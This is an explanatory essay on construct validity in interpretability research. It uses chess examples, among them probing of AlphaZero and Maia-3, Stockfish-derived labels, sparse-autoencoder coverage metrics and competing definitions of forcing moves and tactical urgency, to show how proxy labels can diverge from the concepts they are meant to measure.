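# Construct validity of proxies for human concepts in interpretability research

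## Concepts, labels and what it means to measure one by the other

Interpretability research tries to explain in human terms what a trained neural network computes internally. Many of its results are claims that some part of a network represents a human concept, such as sentiment, deception or a threat in chess. Researchers cannot observe such a concept directly in a set of inputs, so they use a *proxy* to give each input a *label*. The proxy may be a written rule, a score from another program or an annotator's judgement. Measurement theorists call the concept behind the label the *construct*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the evidence supports treating the labels as measurements of the construct. The idea goes back to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl in 1955.

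Chess provides a small example. In the blog post *Fork around and find out part 2*, Litman comes close to claiming that one part of a chess network detects forcing moves, which are, informally, moves that the opponent must answer at once. Litman writes that one layer is "most likely where MAIA 3 resolves forcing moves". Maia-3 is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and was trained to imitate human players of a chosen strength rather than to find the best move. It has eight blocks, numbered 0 to 7. The layer Litman describes is the attention layer of block 5, which carries information from one square of the board to another.

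The measurement behind the claim began with knight forks, knight moves that attack two valuable pieces at once. An earlier post in the series, *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork*, selects knight moves from public games if the knight captures nothing, cannot be captured immediately, and attacks the enemy king and queen together. For 500 such moves, Litman calculated the score the network would give the move if processing stopped after each successive layer, and noted where that score first passed +2.5, a threshold the post calls somewhat arbitrary. About 92 per cent of the forks passed it at the attention layer of block 5, against 18 per cent of second-best moves. Litman then deleted the enemy queen from each board, so that the same knight move gave check but forked nothing. About 70 per cent still passed the threshold at that layer, although only 172 of the 500 moves were still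 the network's first choice. Move strength alone did not seem to explain the pattern, which may instead have reflected how forcing the moves were, since a check restricts the opponent's replies.

That experiment had one label for "knight fork, by this rule" and another for "the same move with the queen gone", but none for "forcing". Litman found that a layer number agreed with the labels rather well. "Forcing" was a later interpretation of that result. It may be a good one, but the same figures fit "gives check" just as well and "is a strong knight move" tolerably. Every position in the set involved a knight, a problem Litman raised at the end of the same post.

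### The tools and the chess

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. In Maia-3 they form a list for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates those lists. A *probe* is a simple model that a researcher trains to predict a label from activations. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes it, the probe learns to tell activations from positive examples of a concept apart from those of negative examples. *Decodability* is the probe's accuracy on inputs outside its training set. (Litman's posts use "decodable" differently, for a move that already scores highly when one reads the network off at an early layer. They train no probe.)

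Sparse autoencoders start without labels. They re-express activations as a much longer list of candidate *features*, only a few of which are active on any one input. Somebody then looks at the inputs that activate a feature most and writes a description of it. *Chessformer* (2026), the paper on Maia-3, did this with a similar method called a transcoder. One feature was described as a square from which the player's knight can give check, another as "Either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option", and a third as "Not interpretable". Here people apply human concepts at the end of the process instead of the beginning, but they still have to use judgement. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) accordingly treats every such description as a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour.

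*Ablation* means removing one component's output and measuring how the network's output changes. Block 5's attention layer has eight attention heads, units that work in parallel. When Litman removed one of them, the fork's score fell by 2.94 on average. Removing any other head in that layer lowered the score by at most 0.14.

A later paper, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026), plainly defines most of the chess terms. A *check* is a move that attacks the enemy king, which the opponent must deal with immediately. A piece is under attack if an enemy piece could capture it next move. It is a *defended piece* if its own side could then recapture on that square, and it is *hanging* if it is under attack and has no defender. A *quiet move* captures nothing and gives no check; Litman's stricter version also creates no new attack and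 does not leave the moving piece hanging. An *engine evaluation* is the number that a chess program such as Stockfish assigns to a position after searching ahead. It is usually given in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn's value, so a lead of 300 centipawns is worth roughly an extra knight.

### From a word to a number

Political scientists have had the same difficulty with words like "democracy". *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) distinguishes four levels between a word and the number used to measure it. The right-hand column below applies them to an invented measure of forcing moves that a researcher could run today.

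| Level | What it contains | Forcing moves |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All the meanings people attach to the word | Whatever players have in mind when they call a move forcing |
| Systematized concept | The explicit definition one researcher adopts | A move after which only one reply avoids serious loss |
| Indicator | The measuring procedure | An engine rates the best reply at least 200 centipawns above the second best |
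| Scores | The result for each case | "Forcing" or "not forcing" for each move in the data |

The definition already excludes some moves that most chess players would call forcing. For example, a check that leaves the king three safe squares fails the definition because it allows three adequate replies.

The procedure then departs from the definition. Suppose White blunders a queen. Taking it is some 900 centipawns better for Black than any other move, so the rule marks White's blunder as forcing. But Black could ignore the queen and be no worse off than before. The definition is about avoiding loss, whereas the procedure compares two numbers, and the gap between them is just as large when the opponent has something to gain.

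Running the procedure adds further errors. An engine with a tenth of a second per position will overlook long defences, and the 200-centipawn margin may vanish when it gets more time. If the move is checkmate, there are no replies to compare, so the label depends on how the programmer handled that case. This occurs in the position Litman uses as a running example, where the forking move is also checkmate.

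The choice of cases also matters. Litman took forks from games in which somebody had played them, so the sample may leave out forks that are hard to find, as the posts acknowledge. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt the four levels to the evaluation of AI systems. They note that sampling traditionally falls outside the scheme, although it determines whether the scores generalise and to what.

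A comparison of two sets of forks in Litman's paper shows how much the definition can matter. The paper measures how far the computation behind a move shifts towards later layers as Maia-3 imitates stronger players, minus the shift for the best other move in the same position. This excess was 0.513 layers for knight forks of king and queen, but 0.202 layers for chess puzzles tagged "fork", a tag that covers any piece attacking any two targets. Somebody who read only that "forks" shift deeper would not know which number to expect. The two sets also come from different sources and involve different pieces, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

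Machine-learning researchers came to the scheme partly through work on fairness. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that computer scientists tend to conflate a construct with its *operationalization*, the procedure used to measure it, and that many of the harms discussed in the fairness literature come from the mismatch between the two. Wallach and colleagues add that researchers often appear to go straight from the background concept to the measuring instrument. Their example is a pair of benchmarks for stereotyping whose definitions were so general that crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes writing a structured specification of the concept before writing any labelling guidelines.

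Litman's fork labels do well here because they follow an explicit rule that a reader can dispute. The label "forcing" was treated as the concept itself, though it was defined in only half a sentence (a move "requiring an immediate response"), written after the experiment had run.

The two accounts differ over whether a poor definition makes a measure invalid. Adcock and Collier ask only whether the scores can be interpreted in terms of the researcher's own definition, and they treat disputes about the background concept as important but separate. By that standard, someone who defines a forcing move as a check and counts checks correctly has a valid measure. Wallach and colleagues also separate debates about the concept from debates about the procedure, but they apply the tests of validity to both. Their wider standard seems better for interpretability, because the claims that circulate use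 the everyday word and few readers look up the definition.

### Too little and too much

Specialists in educational and psychological testing, whose shared reference work is the American Educational Research Association's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, have names for the two main ways a proxy can fail to match its construct.

*Construct underrepresentation* means that the proxy leaves out cases that belong to the concept, as the check with three safe replies does. Adcock and Collier note that several well-known scholars included universal suffrage in their idea of democracy but then used indicators that measured only whether men could vote.

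A proxy has *construct-irrelevant variance* when it varies with something that is not part of the concept. In the blundered queen example, the label depends on what the opponent can win, not on what the opponent must prevent. Jacobs and Wallach describe a more consequential case, in which American health systems used models that predicted patients' future costs of care as a proxy for their need for care. Costs also depend on access to care, and Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs. Researchers examined one such model and found that only 18 per cent of the patients it selected for extra help were Black. Even perfectly accurate cost predictions would not fix this problem.

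A proxy can have both faults at once, and fixing one may worsen the other. For example, adding "or captures something" to the rule for forcing moves would make it include many captures that require a recapture, but also the capture of a stray pawn that the opponent can ignore.

### The same answer twice

Validity is easy to confuse with *reliability*, which asks whether a measurement gives the same answer when one repeats it. Jacobs and Wallach explain the difference through a person's height. If *h* is the true height, the *n*-th reading is

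ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where εₙ is the error of that reading. When the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches *h*. Now let the ruler have a worn end, so that every reading comes out too high by the same amount *b*. The readings become h + b + εₙ, and their mean approaches h + b however often one measures. The scatter in ε is a problem of reliability. The shift *b* is a problem of validity, and repetition does nothing for it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), on language models as judges, draws the line in the same place, between random and systematic error. Methodologists do disagree, as Adcock and Collier report, about whether scores with a great deal of random error can still count as valid "on average".

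A fixed rule applied by a computer always gives the same chess position the same label, but that label may be wrong. All of the rule's error is systematic and falls on particular kinds of move, such as every check with several safe replies or every blundered queen. These errors are a bigger problem for probing than an annotator's random lapses of attention, because a probe can learn to predict them on positions it has never seen, and its accuracy rises when it does.

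The two faults also need different fixes. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) points out that an invalid measure may still be a good measure of something else, while an unreliable one may rest on sound ideas about the construct and need only better execution. For example, a rule that marks checks in chess measures checks very well, even though it is a poor measure of forcing moves.

### Concept, label, network

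So far we have asked how closely the label matches the concept. A claim about a network also depends on how closely the label matches what the network computes. Researchers often present evidence about one match as if it settled the other.

A chess network might have a component that computes exactly whether a move gives check. If a researcher labels checks as "forcing", a probe trained on those labels could be right every time, and ablating the component could destroy the network's handling of checks. The label would then match what the component computes, but the claim that the component detects forcing moves would still be false, because it ignores every forcing move that is not a check. Further ablations of the same kind would never reveal this error.

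Suppose instead that a panel of grandmasters labels the moves, that their labels capture the concept perfectly, and that a probe predicts them with 95 per cent accuracy. The network might still represent only that a piece has landed near the enemy king, which correlates with forcing moves in that data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this possibility and a second one, that the probe may read information that later layers never use. Adding more grandmasters to the panel would not resolve either problem. The survey of sparse autoencoders similarly distinguishes three claims about a sentiment feature: that it predicts sentiment, that it can be used to steer sentiment, and that it carries the model's own decision about sentiment. Each claim needs its own test.

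A probe's score shows whether a network encodes a label. Whether the network also encodes the concept depends on how closely the label matches the concept, which the score doesn't measure. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) therefore concedes too much when it cautions that a score shows whether a network encodes a concept but not how.

Litman's series had problems at both points. In the next post, *Fork around and find out part 3*, ablating the same attention head changed the score of a pawn fork by an average of only 0.10 over 250 positions. A pawn that attacks king and queen together is a fork by any definition, so the label was sound, but the head did not handle forks as such. With "forcing", the problem is in the label itself. This matters because, as Litman notes in the post's list of limitations, the rules for picking moves are "upstream of every figure and datum".

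## How chess concepts become labels: the AlphaZero study and its successors

Many of the labels in later chess research derive from a study of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether such a program would still arrive at human concepts. A network trained on human games or human text might contain them only because it imitates people, but that explanation doesn't apply to AlphaZero. The study looks only inside AlphaZero's network, which estimates who will win and which moves are worth considering, and not at the program's search, which consults the network hundreds of times per move.

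### Any function of a position

The study defines a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. For example:

c(position) = 1 if the player to move has a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise

By this definition, the number of pieces on the c-file is as much a concept as king safety. In Adcock and Collier's terms, the researchers start with the indicator and take the concept's name from the function. This makes the labels easy to produce and exactly repeatable. A program can attach more than 200 of them to every position in a large archive.

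Ninety-three of the functions come from Stockfish 8, an engine released in 2016. Its programmers wrote the evaluation by hand as a sum of sub-scores, such as mobility, king safety, space and threats. Each sub-score has a middlegame version, an endgame version and a blend of the two that depends on how far the game has gone. Many sub-scores exist separately for White and Black. McGrath and colleagues concentrate on the difference between the two sides' blended scores because Stockfish uses it in its evaluation. They chose version 8 because a book had already compared AlphaZero's play with it.

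The researchers wrote another 116 functions themselves, for forks, pins, open files and pawn structure. Their rule for a knight fork is that a knight attacks two pieces from among rook, queen and king, and that no enemy piece is pinning the knight. Krishnan and Martens (2022), in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, also put forks into code, by adapting a rule from a logic-programming system of 1992. Their rule covers any piece that can move so as to attack the king and something else. With Litman's rule from the previous section, that makes three definitions, and they disagree about quite ordinary positions:

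| After the move | Litman | McGrath and colleagues | Krishnan and Martens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight safely attacks king and queen, having captured nothing | Fork | Fork | Fork |
| The same, but a pawn can take the knight | No | Fork | Fork |
| A knight attacks two rooks | No | Fork | No |
| A queen attacks the king and an undefended rook | No | No | Fork |
| A knight attacks two undefended bishops | No | No | No |

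Most players would call the last case a fork too.

A labelling rule can be hard to check from a paper even when it exists as code. Doubled pawns are two or more pawns of the same colour on one file, but the AlphaZero study describes its label for them as "True if a file contains one or more pawns of a given colour", which holds in nearly every position. The error is probably in the description rather than the program, but most readers see only the description. Another group of labels records whether the next move in the actual game was a capture on a certain square. These labels depend on the player's choice, so they aren't strictly functions of the position, although the study's own definition requires them to be.

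### Reading the labels out of the network

The researchers picked 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games. They computed the labels and AlphaZero's activations for every position and removed duplicates. For each numerical label, they used 100,000 positions to train the probes, 30,000 to tune them and another 30,000 to test them. Because the positions came from human games, they stayed the same while AlphaZero's style of play changed during training.

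AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks, and after each block there are 16,384 activations, written here as the list *z*. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds a constant, so its prediction is w·z + b. To fit a probe to a label *c*, the researchers chose the *w* and *b* that minimise

(1/N) Σₙ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ| + λ|b|

The first term is the average squared error over the *N* training positions. The other two terms form a penalty of strength λ, which pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. A probe that relies on few activations is less able to compute the concept itself, so its success is better evidence about the network. For yes/no labels, the researchers squeezed w·z + b into the range from 0 to 1 before comparing it with the label.

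On the test positions they scored numerical labels by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − prediction)² / Σ(c − mean of c)²

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes/no labels, the score is twice the accuracy minus one, so random guessing scores 0 on average.

Forks and pins are uncommon, so the researchers balanced the data for each yes/no label with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. This is reasonable for comparing layers, but it makes the scores higher than they would be in ordinary play. Suppose that 2 per cent of positions contain a certain kind of fork, and that a probe is right 90 per cent of the time both on positions with the fork and on positions without it. On balanced data it scores 0.8. In ordinary games, only about one in six of the positions it marks as containing the fork would actually contain it, because positions without the fork are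 far more common.

McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each label, at each block, on copies of the network saved over a million training steps. Many labels started to become decodable at around 32,000 steps. From 64,000 steps onwards, the probe for Stockfish's total score had an r² above 0.75 after ten blocks. For some labels, especially those about pawns, the probes' scores never rose far above zero. A second training run gave similar results.

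### What the two controls rule out

A probe's high score might mean only that the label is easy to read off the board. To check for this, the researchers also trained probes on the network's raw input, which encodes where the pieces stand. Those probes could count each side's pieces accurately, so a high score for piece counts deeper in the network is no evidence that AlphaZero has learned anything.

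This control depends on the penalty in the probe. An unrestricted linear probe could compute the material difference between the two sides from the input, since it is one weighted sum minus another. The study's probes could predict it only after the network had been trained, which the researchers attribute to the limited number of inputs a sparse probe can use. A network block also supplies more than twice as many numbers as the input does (16,384 against 7,616), which may help a probe even when the network has learned nothing. The early checkpoints help rule out size as the explanation, since their blocks were just as large and Stockfish's total score was barely decodable from them.

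The second control replaces the label with a random number for each position. It is meant to show that the probes find something specific to a concept rather than simply separating arbitrary points. It gives little evidence of this, because the probes are scored on positions outside the training set, where no probe, however flexible, can predict random numbers. A score near zero is therefore almost guaranteed. The control does rule out faults in the procedure, such as copies of training positions in the test set.

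*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* (2026) probes language models for properties of a game board before and after reinforcement learning. As a control, it shuffles the real labels instead. It scores the probes by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Shuffled labels averaged 0.50 and never exceeded 0.61, and the paper concludes that its probes are not powerful enough to reach a high score by overfitting. The same objection applies, because these scores also come from held-out data. The shuffles are more useful for showing how high a score can get by luck. For one label, "strategic situation", linear probes scored 0.686 before reinforcement learning and 0.684 after it, both only modestly above 0.61.

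Neither control would show that a probe is tracking something merely correlated with the label. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this and add that testing on held-out positions doesn't help, because the same correlation is present there.

### Where the probe and the engine disagreed

The researchers also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. For block 10 of the fully trained network, they looked at the worst 0.05 per cent of the test positions, about 15 out of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

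This happens because Stockfish does not rely on the score when captures are pending, but searches further. Suppose Black has just taken White's queen and White is about to take back. Stockfish's evaluation function scores Black as a queen ahead, but the engine would look past the recapture before using a score. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the recapture. The researchers applied Stockfish's evaluation function on its own to every position, including those where its programmers never meant its score to be final.

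These positions lower the probe's r², although its estimate of which side stood better was probably more accurate than the engine's. An engine label can therefore make a network look worse than it is. The evidence is limited to a handful of positions for a single label, and McGrath and colleagues suspect that the case is exceptional and that many other errors are simply failures of the probe. However, they report that this was the first combination of label, block and checkpoint they tried.

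They also acknowledge other limits. No r² threshold establishes that a network represents a concept. A sparse probe may miss information that the network spreads over the board. For example, if the network has one activation per square to mark a queen that the opponent can capture, the probe may keep only the activations for squares where queens are most often capturable. Stockfish 8 is an arbitrary choice of "ground truth", since other engines, other versions and individual grandmasters would all judge positions differently. It is also not always possible to change a single concept to see what depends on it. If a queen is shielding its king from an attacker, for instance, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

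### What Stockfish counts as a threat

Chess players usually use "threat" to mean something they will do next move unless the opponent responds to it. Stockfish 8's "threats" score is a sum of bonuses. According to McGrath and colleagues, these are for attacks on hanging pieces, pawns that could safely advance and attack a more valuable piece, and possible X-ray attacks by rooks, which run along a line through another piece. Only the first is clearly a threat in the players' sense. A pawn that could advance and attack a rook, for example, does not threaten anything until it has advanced.

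Krishnan and Martens tried a rule of that second kind, which was true whenever a piece could move to attack another. It matched 96 per cent of 325,830 positions from amateur games, and they judged it too general. Even the meaning of "hanging" is not fully settled. In *evaluate loose pieces*, a thread on a forum for chess programmers, one contributor distinguishes a hanging piece from one that is *en prise*, which the opponent can capture but may be defended.

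Stockfish's "threats" score also leaves out checkmate, the most serious threat in chess. It covers threats to pieces, and a separate term deals with the king's safety. In the relevant code, reproduced on a University of Vermont page, the middlegame score is a running total of such terms. Each term only has to contribute to a useful total, so programmers have no reason to make "threats" complete. McGrath and colleagues wrote their own label for mate threats, which is true when the opponent could give mate immediately if allowed to move. That is very close to what a player means by a mate threat. Their probes predicted this label and whether the opponent can capture a queen with high accuracy, but did relatively poorly on "threats". The researchers could not tell whether AlphaZero spreads the information too widely for a sparse probe or values threats differently from Stockfish, but they concluded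 that it computes threats of some kind.

Taking the difference between the two sides' scores causes a further problem. If each player has a rook hanging, the two bonuses roughly cancel, and the position scores about the same as one with no threats. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a later study by several of the same researchers, looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that rank positions as a given Stockfish score does. For middlegame threats, the success rates it lists range from 0.7 to 1.0 when the score covers one side, but from 0.3 to 0.7 when it is the difference between sides. Success rates for mobility drop similarly, so the problem seems to come more from the subtraction than from anything specific to threats.

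Mobility is also described inconsistently. *Giraffe* (2015) reports that Stockfish ignores squares controlled by less valuable enemy pieces. McGrath and colleagues mention only the number of squares a side's pieces attack. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), which uses ten of Stockfish's middlegame terms as human concepts, describes mobility as the number of legal squares available. The last two counts can differ, since a knight pinned to its king has no legal moves but may attack eight squares. Different engine versions may explain some of the inconsistency, but a reader can't know from the word "mobility" alone which of the three quantities a probe has predicted.

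Researchers still use these labels, partly because others have used them. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies Stockfish 8's terms to Leela, an open-source network, to keep its measurements comparable with those in the AlphaZero study.

### Properties that code can check

Other studies have not used engine scores. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) needed a way to grade sparse autoencoders, but nobody had a list of the features a good one should find. They used a small language model trained on the text of 16 million human chess games. The model is never shown a board, yet 99.8 per cent of its moves are legal, and earlier work had shown that probes can recover the board from its activations.

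Their labels are *board-state properties*, functions that return 1 or 0 for a given board. Of the roughly 1,000 properties, 768 test whether a particular kind of piece is on a particular square (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares). The researchers chose the others, such as whether there is a pin, from their knowledge of chess and from the AlphaZero study.

They then treated each autoencoder feature as a detector that is on when the feature exceeds some fraction of its maximum. For each property, they found the feature with the highest F1 score, which combines precision (how often the property holds when the feature is on) with recall (how often the feature is on when the property holds). The average of these best scores is the autoencoder's *coverage*. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, the best feature for a white pawn on b6 scores 0.99 and the best for a black queen on h7 scores 0.23,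 with an average of 0.63.

A label for whether a knight stands on f3 is objective. Unlike the engine score, it contains no bonuses, does not depend on how the two sides' threats cancel out, and stays correct in the middle of an exchange. But most of what interests players is harder to express this way. Karvonen and colleagues have a property for a rook threatening a piece but none for how much the threat matters, which the engine score is at least meant to estimate.

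The researchers also use their own judgement when they choose what to list, and they concede that their measures are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions". Suppose a feature is on exactly when a black queen is on d5 and a white pawn is on d4. If only a tenth of the positions with a black queen on d5 also have that pawn, the feature has perfect precision for the queen but a recall of 0.1, so its F1 is about 0.18. It would score 1 if the combination were on the list. Partly for this reason, the paper adds a second measure, which reconstructs the board from features with at least 95 per cent precision and doesn't require each one to catch every case.

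Researchers can avoid relying on a fixed list of concepts by naming features after finding them. *Chessformer* used this approach to identify features of Maia-3 that correspond to forks and pins, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) adds rule-based statistical tests and players' ratings.

### Motifs that must carry over to new positions

In the newest approach, language models write the rules. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) aim to explain why an engine prefers one move to another. A *motif* is a short Python program that returns True or False for a position. A good motif returns True after the better move and False after the weaker one.

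Many programs pass that test by accident. In one of the paper's examples, "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the two groups of positions but has little to do with why one side is better. Press and Golubev therefore added *nearby negatives*, which are positions reached by playing on from the good move until the player with the advantage makes a weaker move and loses that advantage. These positions look much like the positive cases, so a motif that depends on an incidental pawn tends to be true of them too.

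For each of 100 starting positions from master games, the researchers show the language model four positive and four negative positions. They then test its motif on eight new positives, eight new negatives and eight nearby negatives. The *generalisation score* is the lowest of the three accuracies. The researchers use only quiet positions, with no check and no immediate material tactic. This avoids the half-finished queen exchanges that distorted the AlphaZero labels, but also excludes many of the positions in which threats matter most.

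When asked directly for motifs, eight language models averaged between 0.031 and 0.173. Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, has a model propose motifs over 100 rounds and keeps those that are true more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, unless they largely duplicate a better motif. With BinProp, the averages rose to between 0.174 and 0.296, and Anthropic's Fable 5 had the highest.

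The comparison between methods does not include a random baseline. A program that answered True or False at random for each position would average about 0.35, because the lowest of three accuracies near 0.5 is usually somewhat below 0.5. Real motifs score lower because they tend to give the same answer for similar boards, so accuracy on one of the three groups is often very low. BinProp clearly improves on direct prompting, but its average of 0.296 doesn't show that its motifs usually identify what distinguishes the positions.

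Some outside evidence supports them. The researchers built simple evaluators from sets of ten motifs, and those built from sets with higher generalisation scores more often matched Stockfish's choice of the better continuation (a correlation of 0.66). Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanations in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices, but the confidence interval, 48.5 to 70.9 per cent, includes an even split.

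Motifs have an advantage over Stockfish 8's sub-scores because anyone can read the rules, and the rules have been tested on positions their author had not seen. The method still depends on an engine, however. Stockfish 18 now determines which positions count as winning, and since its evaluation is a neural network, there is no updated hand-written "threats" term for researchers to use. Motifs are selected for how well they predict that evaluation, and Press and Golubev note that this does not test whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning.

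The language model supplies a name along with each program, but BinProp does not test the name. It accepts or rejects motifs only by how often they are true and how much they overlap. Of Fable 5's 20 motifs, 19 combine several chess ideas. For example, the "concrete target" motif can be true because of a profitable capture, pressure on a weak pawn, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king. If a probe predicted this label perfectly, it would still be unclear which of these ideas the network represents.

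## Rival definitions of a forcing move and of tactical urgency

Chess teachers usually explain forcing moves with a list. *The Forcing Move*, a page on a chess tactics website, lists checks, captures and moves that threaten checkmate on the next turn, because the opponent has to "pick from a small set of possible replies". It adds that a simple threat to take a piece may also be forcing. *Forcing Moves*, a Chess.com lesson, includes threats in general and gives a different reason, that the opponent must respond immediately to avoid losing material or the game.

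These descriptions combine the type of move, the number of replies it leaves and what the opponent loses by ignoring it. In textbook examples, these three criteria agree. When a bishop takes a knight, the move is a capture, the opponent has one sensible reply (to recapture), and any other reply loses a piece. A researcher who needs a label has to turn one of these criteria into a rule, and the rules give different labels in less clear-cut positions.

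Chess writers also distinguish a forcing move from a forced one. In *Forced Move*, another Chess.com page, a forcing move compels a reply, and that reply is the forced move. The rules may require the reply, as when a player is in check, or the player may need to reply to avoid a bad outcome, such as losing the queen. Some of the published labels described below pick out forced replies, although their names suggest forcing moves.

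### Four rules for labelling a move

(a) The *move-type rule* labels a move forcing if it is a check, a capture or a direct threat. Threats are harder to program than checks and captures. *Do Attacking Players play more Forcing Moves?*, a Lichess blog post, counted forcing moves in thousands of games by world champions. Even half a second of engine time per move would have been too much, so the program counted a move as a threat only if it attacked an undefended pawn or piece, attacked a more valuable piece, or threatened mate in one. It ignored longer mating threats and moves that set up a tactic. It also excluded recaptures, which it treated as reactions to forcing moves.

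Most of the moves the program marked were threats, the category that needed the most interpretation. The author compared the counts with the players' reputations. Kasparov and Tal, both famous attackers, played slightly more forcing moves than their more positional rivals, but Capablanca played more than the more aggressive Alekhine. This is only weak evidence against the rule, since a player's style may have little to do with how many forcing moves he plays.

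(b) The *reply-count rule* labels a move forcing if it leaves the opponent at most *k* legal replies. Applying it requires no engine or judgment about the position. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses the strictest version, *k* = 1, for one of its language-model test sets, which contains 500 positions in which the side to move has exactly one legal move. That side is in check in 479 of them, so a researcher using the set to study forced replies would have only 21 positions for distinguishing "has one legal move" from "is in check". The paper also excludes positions in which Stockfish found a forced mate. This suits its purpose of comparing centipawn scores, but it removes some of the most forcing positions in chess.

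Counting legal replies is also a crude measure, because a player whose queen is under attack may have thirty legal moves, of which only a few save the queen. *Information and Search in Computer Chess* (2011) defines a "forceful variation" as one in which each move leaves the opponent a limited number of legal or feasible options. Counting feasible options brings the definition closer to what players mean, but someone has to decide which replies are feasible.

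(c) The *gap rule*, which served as the example of an indicator in the first section, leaves that decision to an engine. Let E₁ be the engine's score for the opponent's best reply and E₂ its score for the second-best, both from the opponent's point of view. The gap is

Δ = E₁ − E₂

and the move is forcing if Δ is at least some threshold *T*, such as 200 centipawns. *Statistical analysis of chess games* (2023) follows this gap through whole games and treats a large value as a forced move. One of its examples comes from a game by the grandmaster Ding Liren. At the 25th half-move, Stockfish gave the best move 19 centipawns and the second-best −58, a gap of 77, with no immediate reason for the difference. Ding played neither move. A large gap means that one move is better than all the others, but it may take a very strong player, or an engine, to see why. When players call a reply forced, they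 usually mean that the alternatives fail for reasons they can see.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), an interpretability study, used a small neural network for a similar purpose. It tested whether Leela, the open-source chess network, represents moves that it is likely to play later. The researchers wanted puzzles with only one clearly best move at each step, which they called forcing, because the player's next move would be unpredictable if the opponent had several good replies. They discarded a puzzle if the small network gave the opponent's expected reply a probability below 50 per cent. This measures how obvious the reply is to a weak player, which may be closer to the ordinary meaning of "forced" than the engine's gap is.

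But the resulting set is narrow. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, the opponent replies by moving to the square the player just moved to, largely because many puzzles begin with a sacrifice that the opponent accepts. The researchers report results separately for puzzles where the two squares are the same and puzzles where they differ, and the effects were generally much stronger when the squares were the same. Their findings about forcing lines may therefore apply mainly to accepted sacrifices. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reuses these puzzles for much of its analysis, so the same caution applies.

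(d) The *player-judgement rule* labels a move forcing if a fixed share of a panel of players call it forcing. It is the only one of the four that uses the everyday word directly, but the answers depend on how the researcher asks. In *Typical mistakes Nr 2*, a chess coach describes students who, after several minutes of calculation, cannot say how many checks they have, or count four when there are seven. *The truth about checks-captures-threats* describes experienced tournament players who also miss forcing moves. Neither post gives figures, but if they are right, players asked to list the forcing moves in a position would leave many out. Asking about one move at a time would reduce this problem, although a weak player might still miss the threat behind the move.

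### Measuring urgency

Tactical urgency is a property of a position rather than a move. Informally, it is how much the player to move stands to lose by not acting now. A forcing move leaves the opponent in an urgent position, so researchers can also use a measure of urgency to label forcing moves.

The *pass test* compares acting with doing nothing:

urgency = (evaluation after the best move) − (evaluation after passing)

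The evaluations after the best move and after a pass are both from the point of view of the player to move. If the best move keeps the game level (0) and passing would lose a rook (−500), the urgency is 500 centipawns. Chess rules do not allow passing, but chess programs often include a pass in their search to detect threats quickly.

The test gives no value after a check, because passing while in check would leave the king open to capture and the engine would have no legal position to evaluate. Yet *The Forcing Move* describes checks as the most forcing kind of move.

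In *Threat detection*, a thread on a forum for chess programmers, one contributor objects that the move that punishes a pass is often an unrelated exchange of a more valuable piece, not the threat itself. Preventing that exchange would gain nothing. This is a serious problem when the test is used to identify which piece is under threat. It matters less for measuring the size of the urgency, which depends on the best available move and not on a particular defence.

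The size can still mislead because a chance to win a queen counts as urgent even if the player faces no threat. The gap rule failed in the blundered queen example in the first section for the same reason.

Combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of two-player games without chance or hidden information, has a more precise notion of urgency. It studies games made up of independent components, where each turn is a move in one component. *Temperatures of Robin Hood* (Dargad, Larsson and Balachandran, 2025) describes a component's *temperature* as an estimate of how urgent it is to move first there. *Bounding Game Temperature Using Confusion Intervals* (2019) describes temperature similarly and notes that game-playing programs often use it to find promising moves.

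For example, in the component {4 | −2}, one player, called Left, can move to a result worth 4 points to Left. The other player, Right, can move to a result worth −2 points to Left. Now charge whoever moves a penalty *p*, which turns the component into

{4 − p | −2 + p}

With a penalty of 1 this is {3 | −1}, and both players still want to move first. With a penalty of 3 it is {1 | 1}, and it no longer matters who does. The temperature is the smallest penalty that has this effect, here 3. The value at which the two sides meet, here 1, is the *mean*, an estimate of how good the component is for Left. In a simple component like this one, they are half the difference and half the sum of the two results:

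temperature = (4 − (−2)) / 2 = 3

mean = (4 + (−2)) / 2 = 1

A pass test for Left would give 6, because Left gets 4 by moving and −2 by letting Right move. Here the two measures differ only by a factor of two.

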